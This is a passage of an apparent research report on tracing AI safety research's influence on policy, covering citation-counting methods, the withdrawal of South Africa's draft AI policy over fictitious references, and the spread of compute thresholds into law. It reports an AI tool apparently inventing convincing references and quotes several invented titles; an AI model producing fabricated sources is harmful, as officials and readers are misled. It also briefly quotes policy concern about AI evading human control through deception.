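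### Does indirect influence really dominate?

Cao and colleagues conclude that indirect influence is an important mechanism. This is plausible because an official can learn about an experiment from a review without seeing the original paper, and Newson and colleagues found that obesity plans usually cited reviews instead of individual intervention studies. About half of the government documents in Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger's sample cited only policy sources, so their citations could link them to research only indirectly.

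A document that cites a report gains an indirect link to every article the report cites. One reference can add hundreds of links this way, so the 94% figure does not measure how much influence is indirect.

If the percentages apply to all 1.6 million links, the average document has about 10 direct links and 150 indirect ones. A strategy that cites ten articles and one report that itself cites 150 articles would have almost exactly this split. The drafters might have read all ten articles closely and taken a single statistic from the report.

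An alternative is to count each of the strategy's eleven references once and divide the report's share among its 150 articles. This changes the result completely:

| Counting method | Direct | Indirect | Indirect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every link | 10 | 150 | 94% |
| Count each reference once | 10 | 1 | 9% |

The report may have mattered more than all ten articles together, so the second figure isn't the true share of influence either. The example shows only that the result depends heavily on how we count.

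A footnote in Singapore's guidance on AI agents shows that IMDA adapted one definition from the International AI Safety Report. Counting every indirect link would also connect the guidance to the report's sources on biological weapons, which have nothing to do with that definition. Finding the definition in the report and following only the references attached to it would be more informative.

Indirect links are even weaker evidence of influence in longer chains, which can connect nearly every paper to policy. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* found that 93.3% of papers published since 2015 were indirectly connected to intergovernmental organisations' documents through other papers. Within three steps, the chains reached 37.0% of physics papers and 71.2% of information science papers.

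Reinforcement might seem to solve this, because several routes to an article look like better evidence than one. Cao and colleagues compare two articles, each cited by two policy documents. Both documents citing the first article came from the same agency in the same year. Those citing the second came from different institutions over a longer period, and one of these institutions also cited another article that had cited the second. Cao and colleagues consider the second article's impact clearly broader and more complex.

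Citations from different institutions are probably better evidence of influence than two from the same agency. An extra citation route from a policy document to an article, through another paper that cites the article, is weaker evidence. So many papers cite a famous article that a policy document with a long reference list will often lead to it twice by chance.

The routes may not be independent either. Cao and colleagues found that documents with an indirect link to an article often came from the same region or type of institution as the intermediate document. Suppose an OECD report cites two earlier OECD reports that both took the same paper from one bibliography. This would count as reinforcement, although perhaps only one person at the OECD ever chose the paper.

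Some of the differences between institutions could also come from the database. Overton covers EU law but generally not national legislation, so a study using its data can trace more of the routes by which research reaches policy in the EU than in individual countries. We would want to compare documents of the same type and length before concluding that the EU uses research differently from Singapore.

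### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

As a case study, Cao and colleagues mapped the links between research articles and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Blueprint in 2022 to set out principles for protecting the public from harm caused by automated systems.

A citation map like this can show which articles the Blueprint cites directly and which it is linked to only through other documents. A researcher can then read those articles to check whether any contain the ideas in the Blueprint's principles, but the map can't show where those ideas came from.

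The Blueprint was also not binding, so research could shape its wording without changing what federal agencies did. To claim that a paper influenced US policy through the Blueprint, a researcher would need evidence that the paper changed the Blueprint and that the Blueprint changed an agency's decision. The citation network contains evidence about only the first step.

### Scoring influence by comparing texts

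Jin and Yan (2025), in *Evaluation of Policy Impact of Academic Achievements Based on Text Correlation Analysis*, used text similarity as well as mentions. They compared AI papers and policy texts from 2010 to 2024 using Sentence-BERT, as Mokarrama and Alhoori did. They then combined three measures, called mention influence, topic influence and sentence influence, into an overall score. Judging by their names, these appear to reflect whether policy texts mention a paper, discuss the same topics and contain similar sentences.

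Jin and Yan weighted the measures by entropy, which describes how evenly a quantity is spread. In the standard method, the entropy e of a measure and its weight w are:

e = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) / ln n

w = (1 − e) / (the sum of 1 − e over all the measures)

Here n is the number of papers and p₁ is the first paper's share of the total for that measure. If every paper has the same score, the entropy is 1 and the measure gets no weight. If one paper has the whole total, the entropy is 0 and the measure gets the most weight.

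They combined the weighted measures with a method called TOPSIS. It compares each paper with an imaginary paper that has the best result on every measure, and with another that has the worst:

score = distance from worst / (distance from best + distance from worst)

The weights therefore depend on how much the papers differ on each measure, not on how closely that measure relates to influence. Suppose policy texts mention one of four papers ten times and never mention the others, and the papers' similarity scores are 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. If these were the only two measures, mentions would get 99.8% of the weight. If we first rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1, a common step, mentions would get 67%.

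Jin and Yan found that only a few papers had high policy influence, and that papers' influence differed significantly depending on the criterion. The second finding is a reason to be cautious about the first. If the criteria give different results, we need outside evidence, such as officials' accounts of how they wrote a policy, to decide which criterion comes closest to measuring influence. Jin and Yan mention no comparison with such evidence in their abstract.

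Measuring text similarity has one advantage over counting citations, because it can compare a paper with a policy text that contains no references. But similarity doesn't show which came first. *MAIR* points out that strategies and regulations often inspire later research. If a government announces a programme on trustworthy AI and researchers then write papers to win its grants, the texts will be similar because the policy influenced the research. At a minimum, a study would need to exclude papers that appeared after the policy text.

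### What the studies leave open about AI safety

No published study seems to have counted policy citations of AI safety papers separately. Results for AI research as a whole are a poor substitute. Safety makes up only about 2% of that research, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*. At that rate, about three of the 146 papers in *MAIR* would be safety papers.

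Even a large difference between how often policy documents cite safety papers and other AI papers could be hard to see in results that combine the two. Suppose 2% of AI papers are about safety and policy documents are ten times as likely to cite them as other AI papers. Safety papers would still make up only about 17% of cited papers, so the other 83% would largely determine which journals, countries and authors appeared most important.

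Policy documents may cite AI safety papers more than other AI papers, because they tend to cite papers that other researchers cite often. The Emerging Technology Observatory reports that other papers have cited the average safety article 33 times, compared with 16 times for AI articles overall. But a few famous papers can raise an average considerably, so the typical safety paper may not have this advantage.

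However, software that mainly recognises journal articles would miss much of the research on safety cases because of how researchers publish it. Safety cases are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists research on them from the UK AI Security Institute, AI companies and research groups, as well as work that the International AI Safety Report cites. None of the cited work on safety cases for alignment had gone through formal peer review.

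*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) comes closer to isolating safety papers. It used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help identify papers on safety and reliability, then compared the institutions that produced them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the major US universities in the study. But these citations came from other researchers, so they don't show whether governments also rely more on the companies' safety research than on the universities'.

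## What do citations of AI safety research do in strategies and official reports?

The national AI strategies discussed here take ideas from AI safety research but rarely credit a paper for them. Reports that researchers write for governments cite the field extensively, and some of these researchers cite their own work. South Africa's draft AI policy listed at least six references that did not exist.

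The examples below illustrate what a citation can do in strategies and official reports. They are not a sample, so they don't show how often each use occurs.

### Reports that researchers write for governments

In July 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) set out the safety research that its lead writers and other experts considered most urgent. Casper, Mindermann and a third lead writer, Oskar Galeev, wrote it after a meeting that Singapore organised in May. The more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included academics, staff of government safety institutes and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The main report is about 50 pages long and is followed by about nine pages of references.

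A database could count the Consensus's references as policy citations, even though researchers led the writing and the Consensus describes itself as "not a policy document". Overton's definition of a policy document covers anything written primarily for policymakers, and one part of the Consensus, headed "Implications for policymakers", sorts the research priorities by policy area.

Officials also helped write the Consensus. IMDA, the agency behind Singapore's guidance on AI agents, had one official on the steering committee and two among the writing coordinators. If IMDA cites the Consensus in future guidance, it will be citing a report its own staff helped produce. Ideas also pass from governments into research, since a companion report on managing AI agents draws on frameworks from the US, China, Singapore and the EU.

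The executive summary of the Consensus gives several striking figures without references, such as growth of over 400% in revenue from the most advanced models. Its only research reference supports the claim that companies and countries often share an interest in research on managing AI's risks, even when they compete. The reference reads "Bucknall et al, 2005", but the year is probably a misprint for 2025. The first author is apparently Ben Bucknall of the University of Oxford, a contributor to the Consensus.

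The California Report on Frontier AI Policy (2025) also cites work by one of its own writers. A group of academics and policy experts wrote the report at the governor's request. To show that AI companies disclose too little, they cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they publish. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's lead writers, led the work on the index.

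When experts cite their own papers in a government report, the citations are weak evidence that those papers influenced anyone else. Such self-citation isn't improper, since AI safety is a small field and a government that wants experts on a question will often end up asking the people who wrote the main papers on it. The government's choice of these experts is more interesting, but it may have been based on their reputation rather than on any particular paper.

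Some people also worked on more than one report. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, is on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, and Stephen Clare, a contributor to the Consensus, lists the International AI Safety Report as his affiliation. If both reports cite the same paper, the two citations are not independent endorsements.

A researcher could account for self-citation by giving two counts for each paper, one of all citations and one that excludes reports any of the paper's authors contributed to. The second count would be too strict for a report like the Singapore Consensus, which has over 100 contributors, because it would leave out citations that the lead writers would have included anyway. The gap between the two counts would still show how much of a paper's apparent influence depends on its own authors.

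### Strategies that use safety ideas without citing papers

In its 2021 strategy, the UK government promised to take the risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously but gave no source for the idea. The White House called for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness in America's AI Action Plan (2025). Safety researchers use "control" for methods that prevent an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is trying to. The White House credits no research on any of the three in that passage.

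The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan (2025), by the technology investor Matt Clifford, recommends that the government continue to expand the research of its AI Safety Institute. This recommendation might matter more to the field than citations would, but a count of cited papers would not include it.

South Africa's draft contains more of these ideas than its references suggest. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) proposes a National AI Safety Institute that would work with similar bodies abroad on "advancing the science of AI safety". It mentions the institute in three chapters, each time without a reference. The phrase "similar international bodies" suggests that officials were following other governments, several of which already had such institutes.

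In another passage of the draft, officials warn that some "highly capable AI foundation models" pose unpredictable risks and need different regulatory thresholds. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many uses. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) had made a similar argument. It also used the phrase "highly capable foundation models" and stressed that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. The idea may have started there. But by 2026 many companies and governments were using this language, and the department had received submissions from Microsoft and Huawei, among others, so the wording alone can't show where the officials got it.

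### What seven citations do

The table shows seven citing passages from three documents. The first five are from the South African draft.

| Citing passage | Cited work | What the citation does |
|---|---|---|
| AI combines the artificial with the intelligent | An introductory article on AI | Defines a term |
| Machine learning is often considered a subset of AI | A study on forecasting electricity consumption | Defines a term |
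| Machine learning draws insights from data and makes industries more efficient | A paper on AI, automation and jobs | Supports a general claim |
| The "push" of the present, "pull" of the future and "weight" of the past shape AI policy | An article on a planning method | Supplies a method |
| People who develop and use AI should respect human rights and the rule of law | Principles from the OECD | Supplies wording |
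| Research on managing AI's risks often serves rivals' common interests (Singapore Consensus) | A paper apparently by a contributor | Supports an argument |
| AI agents have some independence in planning and acting (IMDA's guidance) | The International AI Safety Report | Defines a term |

Only the last two cited works are clearly AI safety research. One helps define a term and the other supports a case for cooperation, so neither directly supports a specific rule.

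In the South African draft, the first 22 footnotes are all in a four-page section that explains AI, machine learning and deep learning. Officials needed definitions and seem to have taken them from whatever sources were at hand. For machine learning, they cite the study of electricity consumption and another on predicting the Nepalese stock market. They also cite a study of heart ultrasound images for their descriptions of two kinds of machine learning.

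These studies may well contain suitable definitions, since many technical papers introduce their methods in a sentence or two. If so, the citations are relevant to the passages that cite them but have almost nothing to do with the policy as a whole. Their similarity scores would probably be low if based on full documents, while a coder who read only the passages would find nothing wrong.

Acemoglu and Restrepo wrote about how automation affects work, which is a major concern of the draft. Officials cite their paper for a sentence about extracting insights from large datasets, but not in the later chapter where they discuss job losses and retraining at length. A full-document score would probably make the reference look well chosen, although officials attached it to the wrong claim.

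The planning method is the best example of use. Officials organised several pages of analysis around three categories from the "Futures Triangle", a method for thinking about what drives or holds back change. Without those categories, that part of the draft would lose its structure. But the method probably affected how officials presented the problem more than what they decided to do about it, since someone using a different method could also have concluded that South Africa needs better internet access and more training.

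### What the South African reference list contains

News reports usually say the draft has 67 references, but 28 of these are submissions that companies, universities and others made during a consultation. Tech Policy Press' *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* is therefore wrong to call all 67 "academic citations". The other 39 include textbooks, news articles and reports, and about 16 of them are presented as journal articles.

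How serious the problem looks depends heavily on which references we count. Six invented works are 9% of all the references but 15% of those that aren't submissions. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) puts the figure at 10% or more of the references to academic sources. The five invented articles that journalists named make up nearly a third of the entries presented as journal articles.

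None of the 39 entries is clearly AI safety research. The closest is a 2019 paper by Cynthia Rudin about "black box" models, whose reasoning people can't follow. Rudin argues that explanations added afterwards can be unreliable, so developers should build interpretable models, which people can understand directly, for high-stakes decisions.

The officials took a different view, asking for "sufficient explainability" and advising against rejecting every system whose decisions lack transparency. Rudin was writing only about high-stakes decisions, so the two positions are not direct opposites. But anyone who counted the paper as an influence on the draft would have to explain why the officials accepted much of what she warns against. A similarity score would not show this disagreement.

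The draft also credits two important sources that are missing from its reference list. Officials wrote that they drew "some inspiration" from the EU's AI Act, and they proposed stricter rules for high-risk systems, as the Act does. They also named the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, as a model to follow. These unlisted sources are better evidence of where the draft's proposals came from than most of the formal references are.

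The consultation submissions are harder to classify. Officials credited them as a group, saying the draft was based partly on 32 submissions, but rarely made clear which idea came from whom. For example, after a proposal to use foreign cloud services, they mentioned "a contrary view" about the security of South African data. Somebody presumably expressed that view, and a researcher could look for it in the submissions, but searching the draft for each organisation's name would miss it.

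Some references cite real works but contain errors. One entry lists an international standard on AI concepts and terminology as ISO/IEC 20546, which is a standard on big data. The correct number is ISO/IEC 22989. Software would credit the right standard only if it matched the title rather than the number. Another entry combines two works under one number, so the figure of 67 is slightly too low.

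### How the draft policy was withdrawn

South Africa's Cabinet finished approving the draft AI policy on 1 April 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, an organisation called Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, on 24 April about problems with the draft. The next day, journalists reported that some of the draft's sources were fictitious.

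News24's *Govt’s draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) describes how its journalists checked the draft policy's reference list. They searched for the articles and asked journal editors about some of them. They found no sign that one journal, the *AI Policy Journal*, existed. The other four journals they named were real but had not published the articles. An editor of the *South African Journal of Philosophy* said that nobody with the first author's surname had ever published there.

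News24 concluded that at least six references were made up but could not establish the exact number. An AI tool had most likely "hallucinated" them, meaning that it had produced false but convincing information.

The department at first referred to "minor referencing discrepancies" and told News24 that these did not affect the substance or integrity of the policy. But Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. In the statement quoted by SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he called the failure "not a mere technical issue" and accepted that it had damaged the policy's credibility. He said the "most plausible explanation" was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them (IOL, 2026).

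A month later, Malatsi and his officials answered questions in Parliament. Moonstone reports that the department had suspended two officials while it investigated. They had acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the document without disclosing it during drafting. Malatsi blamed the lack of disclosure and the failure to check the sources, but did not object to the use of AI as such. He accepted that the department had "a systems challenge and equally a people challenge".

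A government notice dated 12 June then formally withdrew the draft policy. The department planned at that point to send a new version to Cabinet by November and publish it for comment in January 2027, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

The redraft of South Africa's AI policy has since fallen behind schedule. In September, Whitehead (2026) reported that it was slipping to March 2027, in an article whose title, *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, quotes Malatsi's account of what went wrong. In October, van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, confirmed that the redraft was due before Cabinet by March, with public comment only after that. TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that in late November the officials rewriting the policy told members of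 Parliament they had no mandate to brief them. The parliamentary committee was also considering a proposal for a dedicated AI law.

### Where the invented references may have come from

The department's most senior official, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, gave Parliament another possible explanation. According to Moonstone, she traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When the committee's chair asked whether the fictitious references had come from that document, she would not confirm it because the investigation was still under way.

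A false reference can easily spread this way. Newson and colleagues suspected that some officials in New South Wales had reused references from earlier policy documents. But copying from the Chilean document does not explain the invented titles very well. Four of the five that News24 lists mention South Africa, and the fifth is about Africa, so a Chilean document would have had little reason to cite any of them. An AI tool might have adapted references from the Chilean document to a South African setting, or invented the titles separately when someone asked for local sources.

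The five invented articles are in the reference list, but none of the draft's first 24 footnotes cite them. They look like token citations, since officials could have removed them without changing any passage those footnotes support. This gives some support to the department's first response. If no part of the policy depended on the invented articles, removing them would not change its substance, but it would also mean they were only there for show.

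These five references cite papers that don't exist and so can't have influenced anybody. They show that a citation can look normal even when it reflects no influence, since each lists authors, year, journal, volume and page numbers. Cabinet approved the document, and the department's own checks raised no concerns before publication.

Undisclosed use of AI also makes citations of real papers harder to interpret. An official might ask a chatbot for sources to support a paragraph on testing AI models, then cite a relevant paper from its answer without reading the paper. Nothing in the document would reveal this. Chatbots would probably tend to suggest well-known papers, so the most famous safety papers could be cited more often in policy documents without more people in government reading them.

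The redraft of South Africa's AI policy will give researchers an unusual chance to test whether the references matter, because they can compare the two versions passage by passage. Polity's *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026) reports that a panel of seven outside experts will recommend revisions and replace flawed citations. If the new references are real but the proposals remain the same, officials probably found sources for decisions they had already made. It would be much better evidence of influence if a proposal changed and the new text credited a study for the change.

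The comparison would be imperfect because the panel members might change a proposal based on their own expertise and add a study afterwards. There were also other reasons to revise the draft, which DLA Piper argued had shortcomings even before the scandal. The firm pointed out that the draft did not explain who would pay for a proposed fund to compensate people harmed by AI, and better references alone would not answer that question.

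### Faulty references in other official documents

The AI Incident Database's record of the South African case, *Incident 1467*, points to another report of fictitious references, in a white paper from the country's Home Affairs department.

Outside researchers found errors in cyber threat reports published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Tech Policy Press reports that, by one count, 26 of the 492 footnotes (about 5%) in one report were incorrect. ENISA later corrected some of the links in a revised version. A US government report on children's health cited studies that did not exist. *The Washington Post* found that dozens of the report's footnotes contained "oaicite", a marker that OpenAI's software leaves behind.

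The ENISA figure is not directly comparable with the South African one because it covers all incorrect footnotes, including those with a bad link to a real source. The author may have read that source and used it properly. A researcher studying influence would want to correct the link and keep the citation, but remove any citation of an invented work.

A 5% error rate can often be ignored in a count of several hundred citations, as long as the errors are spread evenly. But a national strategy might cite only two or three safety papers, so a single invented reference could change the result completely.

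### Would a relevance check catch an invented paper?

A similarity score would probably make an invented paper look highly relevant, because an AI tool that makes up a source for a South African AI policy will tend to give it a title about AI policy in South Africa. Real papers have titles that suit their own subjects, which may be much further from the policy's.

We can see this with a very simple score for the titles in the draft. Leave out minor words such as "and" or "the", and give every other word equal weight. The cosine of two titles is then:

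score = shared words / √(words in first title × words in second title)

The draft's title contains eight such words: "draft", "South", "Africa", "national", "artificial", "intelligence", "AI" and "policy". One invented title also has eight, four of which appear in the draft's title, so its score is 4 / √(8 × 8), or 0.50.

| Title in the reference list | Status | Words | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
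| Artificial Intelligence and Ethics in Emerging Economies: The Case of South Africa | Invented | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| The Impact of AI on Social Justice in South Africa | Invented | 6 | 3 | 0.43 |
| An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence | Real | 3 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work | Real | 4 | 2 | 0.35 |
| Deep Learning | Real | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |

The five invented titles that News24 lists score an average of 0.39, compared with 0.16 for the 16 different works cited in the first 24 footnotes. Across the 80 possible pairs of an invented title and a cited work, the invented title scores higher in 67 and ties in one.

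This score is crude, and it counts "deep learning" as unrelated to AI. A good embedding model would score the two as related, which would narrow the gap. The invented titles would probably still score higher, because an article about regulating AI in South Africa, if it existed, would be closer to the draft's subject than a technical article on deep learning.

Comparing cited papers with uncited ones would not solve the problem either. An invented title could easily score higher than a real uncited paper, and the researcher would then count the higher score as evidence that officials chose their sources well.

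Scoring abstracts or full texts offers some protection against invented papers, which have neither. But researchers usually drop papers whose text they can't find, which is part of the reason Mokarrama and Alhoori lost most of their sample. They would drop an invented paper along with genuine papers behind paywalls, without noticing that it had never existed.

Citation databases have a similar limitation. Overton's matching process should exclude most invented papers, but it also misses many real arXiv preprints. Either way, the database shows no citation. A researcher who reads the reference lists directly will find the preprints, but will also have to identify the invented papers.

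Before scoring anything, a researcher should therefore check that each cited work exists:

1. Search for the exact title in Crossref, on arXiv and in a general academic search engine.
2. If the reference includes a DOI or a link, open it and make sure that it leads to the work named. A real DOI can belong to a different paper.
3. If the search finds nothing, look at the journal issue and page numbers given in the reference.
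4. If the article isn't there, ask the journal's editor or the supposed authors.

A failed search is not enough to call a work fictitious. The misprinted year in the Singapore Consensus could cause a search by author and date to fail, and small journals and government reports are often missing from the main databases. The replies from editors made News24's findings much stronger than failed searches alone would have.

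The check should also cover footnotes, because they don't always match the reference list. The draft's footnote on the Futures Triangle cites a 2008 article, but the list contains a different article by the same author, from 2023. News24 reviewed the reference list, and a check of that list alone would have missed the 2008 article.

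## How does AI safety research reach laws that cite no research?

News24's journalists exposed the South African draft by checking its reference list. That check would not work on most statutes, because laws seldom cite research. Even so, ideas that safety researchers had proposed have become law in the EU, California and New York. We can trace two between documents: a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, and a duty on AI companies to write a safety framework. In both cases, it is easier to show that governments copied one another than that the first government took the idea from a paper.

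### Where the references go instead

A statute consists mainly of duties, definitions and penalties, and citing a study would not make any of them more binding. A citation could also force a court to decide whether the study affects what the law means. Legislators may support the same clause for different reasons, and they don't need to agree on a source to pass it.

Officials usually give their reasons for a law in separate documents, many of which cite research. The European Commission publishes an impact assessment with its major proposals. In California, committee staff analyse each bill and list its supporters and opponents. US agencies explain their proposed rules and respond to public comments. Governments also sometimes ask experts for a report before legislating.

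Impact assessments don't always cover the provision a researcher wants to trace. The Commission published its assessment for the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before negotiators added the compute threshold. A US president can sign an executive order without publishing such an assessment at all.

Without a formal citation, a researcher has to rely on other evidence. The best is a credit in the law itself (a hidden citation) or a drafter's account of where a provision came from, although drafters may have reasons to name one source and leave out another. Unusual shared wording is weaker evidence, because it may have come from a third text. If the same person worked on both texts, they may or may not have carried the idea across. The weakest evidence is that the research came before the law.

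### The threshold in Biden's executive order

Training compute is the total number of operations a computer performs to train an AI model. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, performing 10²⁶ operations in a week would take more than half a million chips.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, first posted in July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed rules for "frontier AI", meaning highly capable models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. In an appendix, they discussed how a regulator might decide which models to cover. One option was to include any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, "for example" 10²⁶ operations. They did not firmly recommend this option, and they warned that as algorithms improved, developers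 would get more capability from the same compute.

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The shared figure of 10²⁶ is weak evidence that the White House used the paper. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, 10²⁶ is roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Anyone who wanted a round number just above the compute used for existing models would probably have chosen it. The White House already had a reason to want such a number, because the voluntary commitments it agreed with leading companies in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than those already released.

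The two texts also describe dangerous capabilities in similar words, and this is harder to explain by chance.

| *Frontier AI Regulation* | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|
| Letting a non-expert "design and synthesize new biological or chemical weapons" | Making it easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons |
| Highly persuasive personalised disinformation | Not listed |
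| "unprecedented offensive cyber capabilities" | "powerful offensive cyber operations" |
| "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" | "evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" |

The order has three of the paper's four examples, in the same sequence, and the last is almost identical, so someone very likely copied the list. But the current version of the paper is dated 7 November 2023, eight days after the order. A researcher would have to find the same words in the July version before concluding that the White House borrowed them. Even then, both groups might have taken the list from an earlier text.

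The White House probably took its separate threshold for biological models from another source, because Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left specialised models out of their definition and suggested more targeted rules for them.

One possible source is RAND, a think tank that advises the US government. In a hostile letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had admitted RAND helped the White House draft Biden's executive order. A RAND spokesperson later said it had contributed initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that RAND played a larger part, which DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) calls "critical".

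Cruz wanted to discredit the order, so he had a reason to overstate RAND's role in it, and RAND had a reason to play down that role once it became controversial. Since even RAND accepts that it made recommendations, we can be fairly confident that it did. Neither side's account shows who proposed the 10²⁶ threshold.

### How the threshold spread

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden signed his order. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* describes the EU as following Biden's example, but the main evidence for this is that Biden acted first.

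The EU also set its threshold ten times lower than the American one. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in AI training has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. The EU threshold covered some models already in use, including GPT-4, while the American one covered no known model. The two governments made different decisions about whom to regulate, and no published measurement of danger settled which threshold to use.

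The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities has a clearer source. Heim and Koessler quote it as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models of the same type. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* quotes an earlier UK government definition, written for the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which describes frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". EU negotiators may well have adapted the British wording.

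Governments took up the term "frontier AI" but mostly defined it by comparison with other models, dropping the reference to danger in the risk-based definition from Anderljung and colleagues. Some of the Anderljung paper's authors had preferred a comparative definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) sets the risk-based definition beside comparative wording from the commitments AI companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024.

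California's first attempt was SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. In a letter quoted by ABC News, Wiener defended the threshold as "a clear way to exclude" many models already known to be incapable of causing critical harm. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a "blanket exemption" for models below the same threshold. The shared reasoning is somewhat better evidence of influence than the shared number, but Wiener was under attack from start-up investors and could have thought of it himself.

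Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models. A year later he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which still defines a frontier model by "a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". The wording matches Biden's order exactly, whereas researchers usually write "FLOP". California therefore put into law a phrase from a federal order that President Trump had revoked in January 2025.

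New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a two-part test like the one in SB 1047, with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, she presented it as building on California's new law, and the amendments she had agreed on with legislators made the two laws more similar.

The evidence is therefore better for the later steps than for the first, and it mostly shows copying. A funder who counted the order, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as three successes for research on compute would be counting one decision three times.

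### Papers that came after the law

Some of the research that seems to support these thresholds appeared too late to have influenced them. In a 2024 paper, Heim and Koessler called the literature on compute thresholds "relatively scarce" and listed four works that suggested using them. Two of the four dated from 2024, after both Biden's order and the EU agreement.

Heim and Koessler concluded that both governments were mostly using thresholds as they recommended, to pick out models for closer examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) praises both governments for using them this way.

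The EU's AI Act counts compute that developers use to improve a model after its main training run, for example by fine-tuning it on specialised data. Heim and Koessler objected that this was impractical and had no empirical basis. SB 53 also counts fine-tuning, so California's legislators either did not know of the objection or did not accept it.

### Would governments have chosen compute anyway?

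Lawmakers might have chosen compute thresholds even without AI safety research, because compute is convenient to regulate. It is a single number, developers can estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can help verify it. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that a law that applies only to certain models needs clear criteria, because a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty.

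But convenience and research overlap as explanations, because researchers wrote much of the literature that describes compute as convenient, and officials may have learned this from them. To find out, we would need to know what other measures the drafters considered and whether anyone had to explain to them why compute was better.

Companies also had an interest in where governments set the threshold. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, predicted that developers above the threshold would spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic and gave feedback on the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. Seven of that paper's 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that rules based on companies' expertise could end up favouring industry. A threshold of 10²⁶ suited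 these companies fairly well in 2023, since it applied to none of their existing models.

But industry was divided. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz attacked the thresholds, and its co-founder Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if 10²⁶ was the size of model needed to cure cancer. Lobbying can explain why the threshold was high, but it does not explain very well why there was one.

Researchers didn't agree with one another either. Sara Hooker, who then led the research division of the AI company Cohere, is an author of the 2023 paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. A year later she wrote that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. She may already have held this view in 2023, since a note in the paper states that being listed as an author did not imply endorsing all of it. The paper therefore can't be counted as support for a compute threshold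 from all 24 of its authors.

*Beyond Training* (2026) raises a newer objection to compute thresholds. Developers can improve a model's answers by using more compute each time it runs, so a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations of training might take only 10²⁴. Neither the EU nor the American threshold accounted for this. If governments respond to research on compute, we would expect them to address the problem when they next revise the rules. SB 53 cites no research, but it requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, and those recommendations may cite research on compute.

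### From company policies to a legal duty

A safety framework is a developer's plan for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what to do about it. It typically names capabilities to test for, sets thresholds, and lists the safeguards the developer will add when a model reaches them. The table shows how safety frameworks, which companies first adopted voluntarily, became a legal duty.

| Date | Text | Main contribution | Best evidence of a link to earlier texts |
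|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Proposes testing for dangerous capabilities and basing deployment on the results | – |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Commits one company to stronger safeguards as its models improve | Order of events |
| October 2023 | UK guidance for AI companies | Recommends "responsible capability scaling" | Shared wording |
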